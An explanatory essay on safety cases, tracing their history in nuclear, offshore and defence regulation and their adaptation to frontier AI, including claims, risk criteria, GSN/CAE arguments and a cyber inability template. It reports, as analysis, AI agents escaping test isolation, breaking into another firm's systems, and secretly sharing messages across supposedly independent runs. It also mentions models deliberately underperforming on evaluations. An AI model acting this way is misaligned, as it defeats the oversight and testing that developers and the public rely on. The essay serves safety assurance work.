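# Safety cases for AI systems and their relation to security assurance

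## What a safety case is and how the idea reached AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The people who build or run the system usually write it, somebody else reviews it, and a regulator, board or senior manager decides whether the system may go ahead. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in the 1960s and later spread to offshore oil, defence, railways and car making. Since 2024, researchers, a British government institute and some AI companies have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, the industry's term for its most capable general-purpose systems.

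### The definition, taken apart

Much of the writing on safety cases goes back to a definition in Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for the safety of military equipment. It defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is "safe for a given application ...". ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety manual, repeats this definition for project teams.

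For example, a paint factory might keep flammable solvent in an outdoor tank. The system is the tank, its pump, pipes and instruments, and the staff who fill it. The application is storing the solvent, which a lorry delivers twice a week. The environment is a yard with a public footpath behind the fence. If the owner switches to a solvent that gives off more vapour, the existing safety case no longer covers the tank, even if the equipment is unchanged.

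The main claim is that the tank is acceptably safe there, for that use. Some risk of fire can remain, but under the ministry's guidance risks should be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". This phrase from British law means that the owner must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm. Solvent lying in the yard and giving off vapour is a hazard, and the harm is the fire that burns the lorry driver. The owner's engineers list the ways solvent could get into the yard (an overfilled tank, a corroded seam, a loose hose) and make a narrower claim about each. For overfilling, they might claim that a float switch near the top of the tank stops the pump before the tank overflows.

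The evidence for that claim could be a log of sixty monthly tests of the switch, all successful. The log's value depends on how the technician did the tests. If he pressed a test button on the control panel, the results show that the wiring and the pump respond, but they show nothing about the float, which has sat in solvent for five years and may have stuck. If he raised the liquid itself, the results are much stronger evidence, because the float had to work too. The argument is the part of the case that explains which kind of test he did and why the results bear on the claim, which the reader would otherwise have to guess.

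A compelling case can persuade a sceptic, and a comprehensible one makes sense to people who did not build the tank. In a valid case, the conclusion follows from the premises, and the argument describes the tank as built, not as drawn. ASEMS accepts many sorts of evidence, from test results and operating history to expert judgement. It also requires some evidence that an engineer might forget, such as proof that the staff in key roles were competent.

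All of this concerns safety, which covers harm that comes about by accident or through the working of the system itself, as when a float sticks. Security is a separate subject that covers harm an attacker causes, for example by jamming the float or reaching the pump controls over the internet.

Engineers use the same form of argument, called an assurance case, for safety, security and reliability. But Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields, despite several efforts to join them. The everyday vocabulary is looser in AI, where companies' "safety" documents routinely address deliberate misuse of models.

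### Prescribing measures or setting a goal

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires the operator of a nuclear site to have a licence. The licence conditions, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now applies them, require the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review its safety cases periodically.

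Most industries at the time worked under prescriptive rules, in which the regulator specifies the safety measures. For the solvent tank, these might be steel of a certain thickness, a retaining wall of a certain height and an inspection every two years. Under such rules, a small firm knows exactly what to do, and an inspector can check it in an afternoon. But the rules cover only the hazards their writers foresaw, and an owner who obeys all of them may never ask what else could go wrong in their own yard. According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s drew attention to this problem.

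Under goal-based regulation, the law sets the result that an operator must achieve, and the operator chooses how to achieve it and must show that it has done so. Britain moved toward this approach with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. *Regulatory reform*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, gives the principle behind the Act as "those that create risk are best placed to manage it". The Act itself did not require anyone to write a safety case.

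That requirement was extended to offshore oil after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this law in 1992. Railway companies came under a similar duty in 1994. In defence, Issue 4 of Standard 00-56 made the developer responsible for demonstrating how the system came to be safe, as the conference paper *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* explains. Car makers followed in 2011 with ISO 26262, a standard for the electronics in road vehicles. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, now covers medicine and aviation as well in its *Assurance Case Guidance*.

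Real regimes combine the two approaches. British nuclear stations keep within fixed limits on radiation doses, and their operators also make a safety case that the reactor poses an acceptably low risk. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, documents this for the country's gas-cooled reactors.

A safety case changes who has to do the convincing. Buhl and colleagues describe the starting assumption as roughly one of guilt, with the system counted as unsafe until somebody gives a convincing argument that it is safe. The regulator must then judge an argument, which is much harder than checking a measurement, and a bad argument can be as long as a good one. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, recalled that the outsourced safety case had "produced a large amount of paper". Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little hard evidence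 that safety cases prevent accidents, and add only that most practitioners believe in them.

Setting a goal is attractive for AI because a regulator who prescribed measures for a frontier model would have to know which ones work, and those change from one generation of models to the next. A goal allows for that change, but it also leaves the reviewer with little settled practice for judging the developer's argument.

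### What AI companies already write

AI developers publish a good deal about the safety of their models, and some of it looks like a safety case from a distance.

An evaluation report, like the factory's log of switch tests, records what testers asked a model to do and how often it succeeded. A system card is a longer document that a developer publishes with a new model, combining such results with a description of the model and its safeguards. It can be informative and still leave readers to work out why the results should make the release acceptable. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case differs because it has to explain why the information in it is sufficient, and its conclusion has to be about the outcome. A conclusion about the process ("We tested the model with the best methods available") or the product ("The design meets the standard") is not enough, because either may be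 true of a system that is too dangerous to release.

A company safety framework is a policy for all of a developer's frontier models, whereas a safety case is about one system in one setting. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, finds that the early frameworks have much the same contents: evaluations meant to reveal a model's full capabilities, a timetable for running them, and conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

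If a developer's framework allows it to sell any model that scores below a certain level on tests of biological knowledge, a safety case for a particular model can rely on that rule. But Buhl and colleagues insist that the safety case must also justify the rule by explaining why a score below that level means the risk is acceptable. A developer that shows only that it followed its own framework has shown compliance, as under the older prescriptive approach, except that the company wrote the rules itself.

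The same paper does treat the two documents as complementary. A safety case can record that a given model meets the framework. It can also allow the framework to make looser promises, such as "the safeguards will be sufficient", when nobody can yet specify the safeguards, because the company will later have to argue that they are sufficient in the particular instance.

### The move into AI

In *Safety Cases* (March 2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that AI developers justify their decisions with a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They sorted the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The fourth category is for far more powerful systems, where people might have to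 defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. Researchers have since built on these categories.

The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. It adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition word for word. It planned to write "sketches" rather than finished safety cases. These were detailed guesses at what the argument and evidence for one safety method might look like, with a focus on models that might act autonomously or escape human control. AISI gave two main reasons for not promising finished cases. Every known method of measuring or reducing these risks rested on unsolved research problems, and experts disagreed widely, even on whether a capable model would try to subvert the measures meant to restrain it. AISI thought capability tests were enough to argue that the models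 of 2024 were safe, because those models could not yet cause the worst harms.

AISI noted that two companies had by then included the idea in their frameworks. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for a future, more dangerous class of model, and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" (a red team is a group that attacks the safety measures to test them).

In October, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published the fullest account of how a company or regulator might use such a document. They broke the ministry's definition into four components (scope, objectives, arguments and evidence) and sketched a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account could use. They said they were not claiming the sketch would be sound, even for near-term systems. In a later AI Security Institute article, *How can safety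 cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, argue that the AI authors took the name and prestige of the safety case but left out much of its method. The argument for borrowing it was that it had served dangerous industries well, and that argument no longer holds if AI developers do something else under the same name. Their main complaint is that the AI papers mostly address whether to release a finished model, whereas in the older industries the case begins with the first design and lasts until the system is scrapped. ASEMS, for example, calls for at least five reports before a military system enters service, the first of them with the business case. Feakins and colleagues note that aircraft engines are safe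 because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that a test flight without a crash is a small part of the argument for their safety.

The complaint about timing seems largely right, though it is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who mention safety cases that start before development. The comparison with engines is weaker. An engineer can calculate what a turbine blade will bear from the shape they chose, whereas a developer has to find out what a model has learned after training it. A safety case for AI will therefore probably always rely more on testing than one for an engine. But this doesn't justify delaying the safety argument until training is over, particularly if training is itself dangerous.

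In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models for others. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, with early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would still require a safety argument earlier than most of the 2024 papers did. This is closer to the Ministry of Defence's practice, in which a project has to show that its tests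 and trials are safe before anyone runs them.

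## The main claim: which system, which setting, how much risk

The main claim of a safety case is the statement that the rest of the case has to support. Reviewers can test it only if it is specific. In 2024, for example, a proposed California bill called for a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". Clymer and colleagues described such requirements as nebulous. A developer could not tell from the quoted words whether the model had to be harmless with its filters switched off, or how long the determination had to hold.

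In the four-part scheme of Buhl and colleagues, the objectives state what it means for the system to be safe enough, and the scope gives the conditions under which the case holds. A main claim therefore combines an objective with a scope, and the arguments and evidence support it. Good evidence can't make up for a bad main claim, because a developer may prove something about the wrong system or show that the risk is low by a measure nobody else would accept.

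### What belongs to the system

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI model to check prescriptions. The model reads the patient's record, looks up each drug in a database and writes a note about any dangerous dose or combination. A pharmacist reads the note, then signs the prescription or sends it back to the doctor. The patient's safety depends on the model, but also on whether somebody keeps the database up to date and whether the pharmacist still reads the prescriptions properly after three months of correct notes. A safety case about the model alone would not cover the database or the pharmacist.

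Engineers deal with this by drawing a system boundary. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) gives the usual rule that the parts the designer controls go inside the boundary and the rest of the world is the environment. If the boundary is too small, the argument misses some risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too big, the designer has to answer for risks they cannot influence. In the pharmacy, a boundary around the model alone would leave out the stale database, while one around the whole hospital would make the developer answer for a doctor who prescribes for the wrong patient.

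*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) counts ordinary software, hardware and human operators as parts of an AI system, along with the models. An agent, meaning a system that carries out chains of actions with software tools, has more parts. *Agentic AI governance*, a legal trade-press article in Solicitors Journal, adds the agent's objective, prompts, memory, credentials and any other agents it works with. Changing one of these parts can change the risk even when the model stays the same. If the hospital let the checker send orders straight to a dispensing robot, the danger to patients would grow a great deal, but a safety case about the model alone would need no revision.

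Writing about the model is still reasonable, because a developer with thousands of customers cannot inspect every pharmacy. To handle this, Habli and colleagues include one argument about the general-purpose model, with its capabilities and guardrails, and another about the wider system that uses it, with its monitoring and human oversight. The two arguments have to fit together. If the developer assumes that a pharmacist checks every note, the hospital has to show that one does, even overnight.

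### The setting, the harms and the time limit

Engineers call the conditions for which they assure a system its operational design domain. Waymo's driverless taxis began with a narrow domain. Skorburg (2026) recounts in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the first deployments carried safety drivers and kept to marked areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was reliably sunny. A safety claim for those deployments therefore did not have to cover driving in snow.

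Habli and colleagues observe that work on safety cases for frontier AI has mostly considered a model's capabilities in isolation from any specific place of use. The free online service in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is open to almost any use. They regard this as a legitimate setting because it still specifies who can reach the model and how. But they concede that nobody can assess every risk scenario for a system so widely used, and that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead.

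Excluding a use on paper does not stop it. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as a use that a developer might exclude, and add in a footnote that the developer may then have to explain how it will prevent that use. Assumptions deserve the same suspicion. One of their examples is the assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. A developer who writes this into the scope has assumed the very thing that most reviewers would want it to prove. (Scope was also a concern for the outside reviewers of a safety case that Google DeepMind published.)

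The main claim has to specify which attackers it covers. Attackers are easy to leave out because safety engineers, as Long notes, usually set adversarial use aside, whereas work on frontier AI has concentrated on it. A member of the public typing requests is a much weaker opponent than a thief who has copied the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and can run the model without the developer's filters.

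The main claim also needs to be limited to particular harms. Buhl and colleagues deal only with catastrophic risks, defined by examples such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. A prescription checker that poisons one patient a week falls far below that threshold. Habli and colleagues want the safety case to cover immediate harms as well, and to address how safety trades off against privacy and fairness. They are right that somebody must deal with these harms, but a single claim about every harm is very hard to support. A developer could reasonably write several narrower claims instead, provided it also lists the harms that none of them covers.

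The claim also needs an expiry date, or an event that ends it. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). They also allow for additional training that uses more than 10% of the original computing power. Once the system improves beyond this margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

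*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how much a safety case can depend on the period and setting it covers. It concerns a model that has learned to be honest through debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The safety case makes four key claims: the model has become good at debate, a good debater is mostly honest, the model will not become much less honest during deployment, and the setting can tolerate some errors. To support the third claim, the developer keeps training the model while it is in use. A research assistant whose colleagues catch its mistakes might meet the last condition, but a robot that dispenses medicine without a pharmacist would not.

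### How much risk is acceptable

The rule that sets how much risk is tolerable is the acceptance criterion. One possibility is a ceiling on expected harm. The developer lists the harmful events that could happen in a year, multiplies the probability of each by the size of the harm, and adds up the results:

R = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first event on the list, h₁ is the harm it would do, and R is the expected harm per year, which must stay below the ceiling. A system with a one-in-ten chance each year of killing one person and a system with a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing a million people both have an expected harm of 0.1 deaths a year, though many people would accept one and not the other. The sum also leaves out any event nobody thought of and doesn't show who would suffer the harm.

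Buhl and colleagues use a related rule in their sketch, which limits the probability of a large disaster. The risk is unacceptable if the system's yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. This separates disasters from smaller accidents, but the same limit applies whether the event kills a thousand people or everybody, and the rule would permit a system that killed 900 people in an accident every year. Nobody can check such a low probability by watching the system, because a developer would need about thirty million years of operation without a disaster to be 95% confident that the yearly probability is below one in ten million. The figure has to come from an argument made of smaller claims that people can test.

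Many industries set two limits on risk. Above the upper limit the risk is unacceptable, and below the lower one the owner doesn't have to reduce it further. Between them, the owner must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", the test that the solvent tank had to meet. For AI, the main drawback of a further measure may be a delayed release, which the developer will probably weigh heavily. The test also depends on which measures engineers know about. If nobody knows how to stop a model from deceiving its users, the risk can be as low as practicable and still be very high, so the upper limit matters a great deal.

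A safety case can compare a system with an existing one instead of putting a number on acceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues mention a common objective for self-driving cars, which is that they be at least as safe as a human driver. Skorburg reports in a personal newsletter that Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. If the figures are right, that is a strong result, but an average over injury crashes is weak evidence about the much rarer crashes that kill many people. The choice of driver also matters, because an average that includes drunk drivers is easier to beat than a sober professional. Many uses of frontier AI also have no predecessor with a safety record to compare against.

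Developers can also look at marginal risk, the extra risk that a system adds to what people can already do without it. This suits misuse, since a model that repeats a poison recipe found in a library adds little risk. Habli and colleagues quote a marginal capability definition from Google DeepMind, which concerns helping a non-expert develop known biological threats "compared to other means". The result depends on which other means the developer counts. If they include competitors' models, every release raises the baseline for the next. Ten successive models that each add 10% to the existing risk would raise it to about 2.6 times its original level, though each developer could truthfully call its own addition small.

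Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Their review, for the organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria that draw on older high-risk industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only what the companies had written down, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper, but outsiders cannot tell when a company changes a limit it has never stated.

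Companies usually set thresholds for capabilities rather than risk, since capabilities are easier to measure. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each capability threshold with a safeguard threshold, so that a model that reaches a given test score may go ahead only with protection of a given strength. They also want the company to show, by modelling how harm could occur, why each pair keeps the remaining risk within its limit.

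The law has so far let companies write their own risk frameworks, including any limits on risk. Developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Code requires signatories to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, although it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises only to keep risk "acceptable", a court would have very little basis for deciding whether it had kept that promise.

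### Rewriting a vague claim

In the pharmacy, the developer might start from the claim that "the model is safe". It can improve on this by naming the system and the setting:

> The prescription checker is safe for adult in-patients at this hospital. The checker consists of version 4 of the model, its written instructions, the drug database and the pharmacist who signs each prescription.

A reviewer can now ask why the claim leaves out children, or who signs at night. But "safe" could still refer to anything from a fatal overdose to a leaked record, so the developer adds the harm, the attackers and the period:

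> For six months, or until anyone changes one of these parts, no signed prescription will contain an error that could seriously injure a patient. This claim covers errors caused by instructions an outsider has hidden in a referral letter, but not harm from leaked records.

Nobody could show that there will be no errors at all. The last rewrite therefore replaces "no signed prescription" with an amount:

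> Fewer than one in 10,000 signed prescriptions will contain such an error.

The hospital can test this by having a second pharmacist re-check prescriptions after the first has signed them. If she finds no dangerous errors in 30,000 prescriptions, a month's work for a pharmacy that handles 1,000 a day, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. This assumes that she misses nothing and that later months resemble the trial. Nobody will probably attack the pharmacy in that month, so the developer has to test the hidden instructions separately by planting some.

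The hospital's board can also see how much risk it would be accepting. At 1,000 prescriptions a day, the ceiling allows about eighteen dangerous errors in six months. The board may well find that too many, particularly if the pharmacists made fewer before the hospital started using the checker.

### When the system is a highly capable agent

Long objected in November 2026 that it isn't clear how to apply the methods of safety engineering to advanced AI systems, or whether they work, because anyone who tries soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. He says these are the problems of agent foundations, a field of theoretical research into what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals. On this view, a developer can't simply state the system's boundary, its environment and the harm at the top of the safety case, because each is hard to define for a highly capable agent.

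The system boundary was hard to draw in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI's agents used an internal package manager, a server that supplies software to other programs, as a message board to share discoveries across test runs that OpenAI had intended to keep independent. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, a post on his blog, Autio (2026) asks whether the agent was the model weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group that communicated. He points out that each answer gives the developer something different to fix. A safety case about a single run would have put one copy inside the boundary and treated the package manager as a harmless part of the environment.

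The environment is hard to specify because the developer has to describe it in advance. Solicitors Journal notes that approval assumes a stable object, whereas even an ordinary business agent's behaviour changes with the documents it retrieves and what it remembers from earlier tasks. A more capable agent may also alter its surroundings or leave them, as OpenAI's agents did when they got round the controls that isolated them from the internet. Harm can also be hard to define. Everyone agrees that a burned lorry driver counts, but if an agent runs part of a company for a year, people will disagree about which outcomes were harmful and which of those the agent caused.

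A developer can respond by claiming less. Buhl and colleagues suggest narrowing the scope when a broad one is too hard to support, and Waymo's early taxis are a good precedent. For example, the developer could limit an agent to working on one company's test code for two weeks, with no network connection, and wipe its memory after every task. The boundary is then the sealed computer, and the list of possible harms is short. Two weeks is also brief enough for staff to keep track of every change to the system.

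How much this helps depends on whether the system stays confined. A taxi cannot redraw its map, but OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation it had put them in. For agents like these, the safety case has to claim that the isolation will hold and give evidence for it. The short period gives little protection if the agent can do its damage in an afternoon. Long's objection therefore looks strong for a capable agent that the public can use for anything, and much weaker for one that its developer can confine.

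But confinement limits a system's benefits. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers and society both gain when a safety case can cover wider use. A developer who has shown that an agent is safe for two weeks on a sealed computer will need a new main claim, and probably a different argument, before selling it to the public.

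## How the argument connects the claim to evidence

No single test can confirm a main claim like "this factory press is acceptably safe to operate", so the writer of a safety case has to break it into narrower claims, and break those down again, until a test report or other document can settle each one. Each step also needs a warrant, the stated reason why the narrower claims or the evidence support the claim above them. Without a warrant, the validity of the conclusion "remains undefined", according to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024).

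### Starting with the hazards

According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers usually identify the hazards first, then assess and control the risk from each, set an acceptable level of risk and record the results. The safety case is then based on these results.

The press example comes from SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). One of the press's hazards is that its drive machinery could trap an operator's hands. The narrower claim is that the owner has dealt with this hazard well enough, and a safety cage around the motor, clutch and belts supports that claim.

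The standard also shows the argument with the hazard left out, so that the cage sits directly under the claim that the press is safe. It calls this a "leap of faith" because the reader can't see what the cage is for. When the hazard is included, an inspector can ask whether a hand would fit through the bars and which other hazards the owner considered.

A writer can instead work upwards from existing evidence, and the standard gives steps for this. This approach will tempt an AI developer that already has test results, but the list of hazards may then include only those the tests cover. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues divides its claim into capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model has crossed none of them, which leaves the study of hazards to whoever drew the red lines.

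### Decomposition, substitution and evidence

The Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation has a separate symbol for the reasoning between a claim and its support. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derives a small set of standard blocks from the structure of real cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) count five kinds of block in the current version of the method. They note that each step usually has a "side-claim" next to its sub-claims, and this is where the warrant goes. Knowing three of the blocks (decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation) is enough to follow most of the AI cases.

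Decomposition divides a claim about a whole into claims about its parts. For the solvent tank, the engineers divided "solvent will not get into the yard" into claims about overfilling, corrosion and loose hoses. The warrant has to show that the list is complete, since a lorry might also reverse into the tank. It also has to show that what is true of the parts is true of the whole. In the hospital pharmacy, every drug on a prescription can be safe at its dose and the combination can still kill the patient. Risks also add up, so ten hazards that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a fire in a given year give a total chance of about one in 100.

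Parts of a system can also affect each other, as OpenAI's test runs did. In Clymer and colleagues' framework, the developer accounts for this by first assessing what each part could do alone, and then what the parts could do by interacting.

Completeness is the harder condition because no test can show that nothing is missing from a list. The best available support is usually evidence about who searched, what method they used, and what went wrong at similar sites. In Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, engineers go through a system part by part and ask how each could fail, so a reviewer can at least check that they skipped no part. The owner of a solvent tank also has records of many earlier tank fires, while the developer of a new kind of AI model has much less evidence to draw on.

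Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. The tank's owner might rely on the manufacturer's tests of an identical float switch. The warrant must show that the two are alike in the ways that matter, but they may not be if the manufacturer tested its switch in water. SCSC gives the example of a claim about new software that rests on tests of the previous version. Tests of AI models nearly always involve a substitution, because the testers want to know about a real attack but can only set an exercise.

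Evidence incorporation is the last step of the argument, linking the narrowest claim to the document that supports it. That claim should state only what the document shows. A log of switch tests can directly support "the pump stopped in all sixty tests", but "the tank cannot overflow" needs more argument. In SCSC's example of the mistake, a writer claims that a plant meets a requirement for several layers of protection but cites only the "plant design", so the reader would have to work out from the drawings what the layers are.

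### How strongly evidence supports a claim

According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method that Bloomfield and Rushby summarise, evidence must do more than support a claim. It must also discriminate between the claim and its alternatives, including its negation. A simple measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E given C) / P(E given not C)

C is the claim and E is the evidence. The numerator is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, and the denominator is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't change the probability of the claim, and a high ratio means it strongly supports the claim.

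Let C be the claim that the float switch will stop the pump, and E a test in which the pump stops. Suppose that a faulty switch is equally likely to have broken wiring or a stuck float, and that the pump stops in 98% of tests if the parts under test work and in 2% if one of them is faulty. When the technician raises the liquid, he tests both the wiring and the float, so the ratio P(E | C)/P(E | not C) is 0.98/0.02, or 49. When he presses the button, he tests only the wiring. A switch with broken wiring then passes 2% of the time and one with a stuck float 98%, so a faulty switch passes 50% of the time on average. The ratio is 0.98/0.50, or about 2.

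An engineer who was initially 50% sure that the switch worked would be 98% sure after it passed one test with the liquid, and about 67% sure after it passed one with the button. After sixty passes with the button, she would still be about 67% sure, because a switch with a stuck float passes the button test as often as a working one does.

The denominator of the ratio is the difficult part to estimate, because someone has to think of the ways the claim could be false and judge how likely each is. This raises the problem of completeness again. In AI testing, the equivalent of the stuck float is a model that could do the task but failed the test because the testers gave it poor instructions.

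### The same argument in GSN

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the other common way of drawing a safety case. Researchers at the University of York created it in the early 1990s, building on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who introduced the term "warrant". It has six main elements, and the examples in the table use the factory press.

| Element | Shape | What it contains | Example |
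|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argument by addressing each operating hazard |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Inspection report on the safety cage |
| Context | Rounded box | Information the reader needs to interpret a goal or strategy | List of operating hazards |
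| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | The list includes every credible hazard |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for accepting a goal or strategy | The industry's standard recommends this approach |

Solid arrowheads mean "supported by" and hollow ones mean "in the context of". A strategy only describes the reasoning. SCSC advises that writers should be able to delete every strategy without breaking the logic, because a claim hidden inside a strategy will never get support of its own.

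The assumption in the table is close to one in SCSC's introduction to the notation. Marking completeness as an assumption is honest, but it leaves what may be the weakest part of the argument without any supporting argument or evidence. The standard's pattern for software is better because it makes completeness a separate goal. The writer then has to support the claim that the engineers have found every way in which the software could contribute to a hazard. SCSC also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to make it true.

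### The cyber inability template

The most detailed early example for frontier AI came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drew up in CAE the case that a developer could make for a model too weak at hacking to be dangerous. Developers were already relying on this argument when they published test results, mostly without spelling it out. One branch of the template runs roughly as follows:

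1. Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more capable, even without safeguards.
3. It would not help a technical non-expert find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice could.
4. It cannot pass a set threshold on exercises in finding such weaknesses.
5. In one particular test, it scored below that threshold.

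The evidence for the last claim is the report on the test. The main claim includes no figure for acceptable risk because Goemans and colleagues thought that nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to one, and that including one would suggest rigour that did not exist.

The argument moves from the first claim to the second by dividing attacks into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel attacks, which no one has seen before. These two groups cover every attack by definition, but only because the second includes everything unforeseen, and nobody can design a test for an attack they haven't foreseen.

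Next, the developer divides conventional attacks into risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. One type of attacker, the technical non-expert, is someone like a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Another, the apprentice, has one to three years of professional experience in security. The developer must test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that demand the least sophistication, because a system that cannot help with these probably cannot help with anything worse.

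That warrant is probably weaker than it looks, because it assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for models, and that a tool useless to a beginner is also useless to an expert. A system might write good attack code but explain it so badly that only a professional could use it. The template asks developers to identify all unacceptable risk models and justify their selection, for instance by citing outside experts, but some attack methods are secret for national security reasons.

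The template substitutes capture-the-flag challenges for real cyberattacks. In these exercises, the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to mark, since the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The developer must show that failing them is good evidence that the system can't help with a real attack, and that the threshold is in the right place. Ideally, the developer would set the threshold by having real non-experts and apprentices attempt the exercises with only an internet search to help them. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer under commercial pressure might choose exercises that its system does badly on, and they suggest that outsiders validate the choice.

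Finally, the developer has to show that the test brought out everything the system could do. The template lists two ways the test could fail to do this: the testers might not try hard enough, or the system might deliberately underperform. It gives no evidence for its assumptions that there are no other ways and that the developer has checked every relevant aspect of the exercises. Goemans and colleagues write that showing a safety analysis is complete is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI.

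The template is useful mainly because critics can see exactly which part of the argument they disagree with. Someone who distrusts the threshold can dispute it without rejecting the rest. But a developer can use the argument only while the claim of inability is true, and could hardly make it about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### A claim with no argument beneath it

Feakins and colleagues criticize the template's branch for novel attacks because it has no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The claim is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. The evidence is proof that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, a protocol for revising the safety case if one appears, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues say this misses a core aspect of safety case notation, which is that an argument explains how evidence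 justifies a claim.

The missing argument hides a gap between the evidence and the claim. Monitoring and emergency plans show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond. They cannot show that there is no risk, because a developer needs them only if some risk remains.

The writer could repair this by claiming that the developer would stop a novel attack before it did unacceptable harm. The writer would support this with narrower claims that monitoring would detect the attack in time, that staff could then shut the system down, and that managers would let them. Goemans and colleagues already mention reasons to doubt each of these. Harm could occur before monitoring detects the attack, a developer cannot recall a model it has released for anyone to copy, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The template attaches all these doubts to one broad claim,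 whereas the repaired version would attach each doubt to the narrower claim it threatens and require the developer to answer it there.

### Four families of argument

The template is an inability argument, the first of the four families that Clymer and colleagues proposed. In such an argument, a team acting as attackers lists plans for causing a catastrophe and designs exercises that anyone carrying out those plans would have to be able to do. The developer must show that the model fails the exercises even after being trained on them, and that it will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, including after any modification. The hardest claim to justify may be that the team was about as good as real attackers at thinking of plans.

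A control argument is that measures around the model would prevent a catastrophe even if the model were capable of causing one and tried to.

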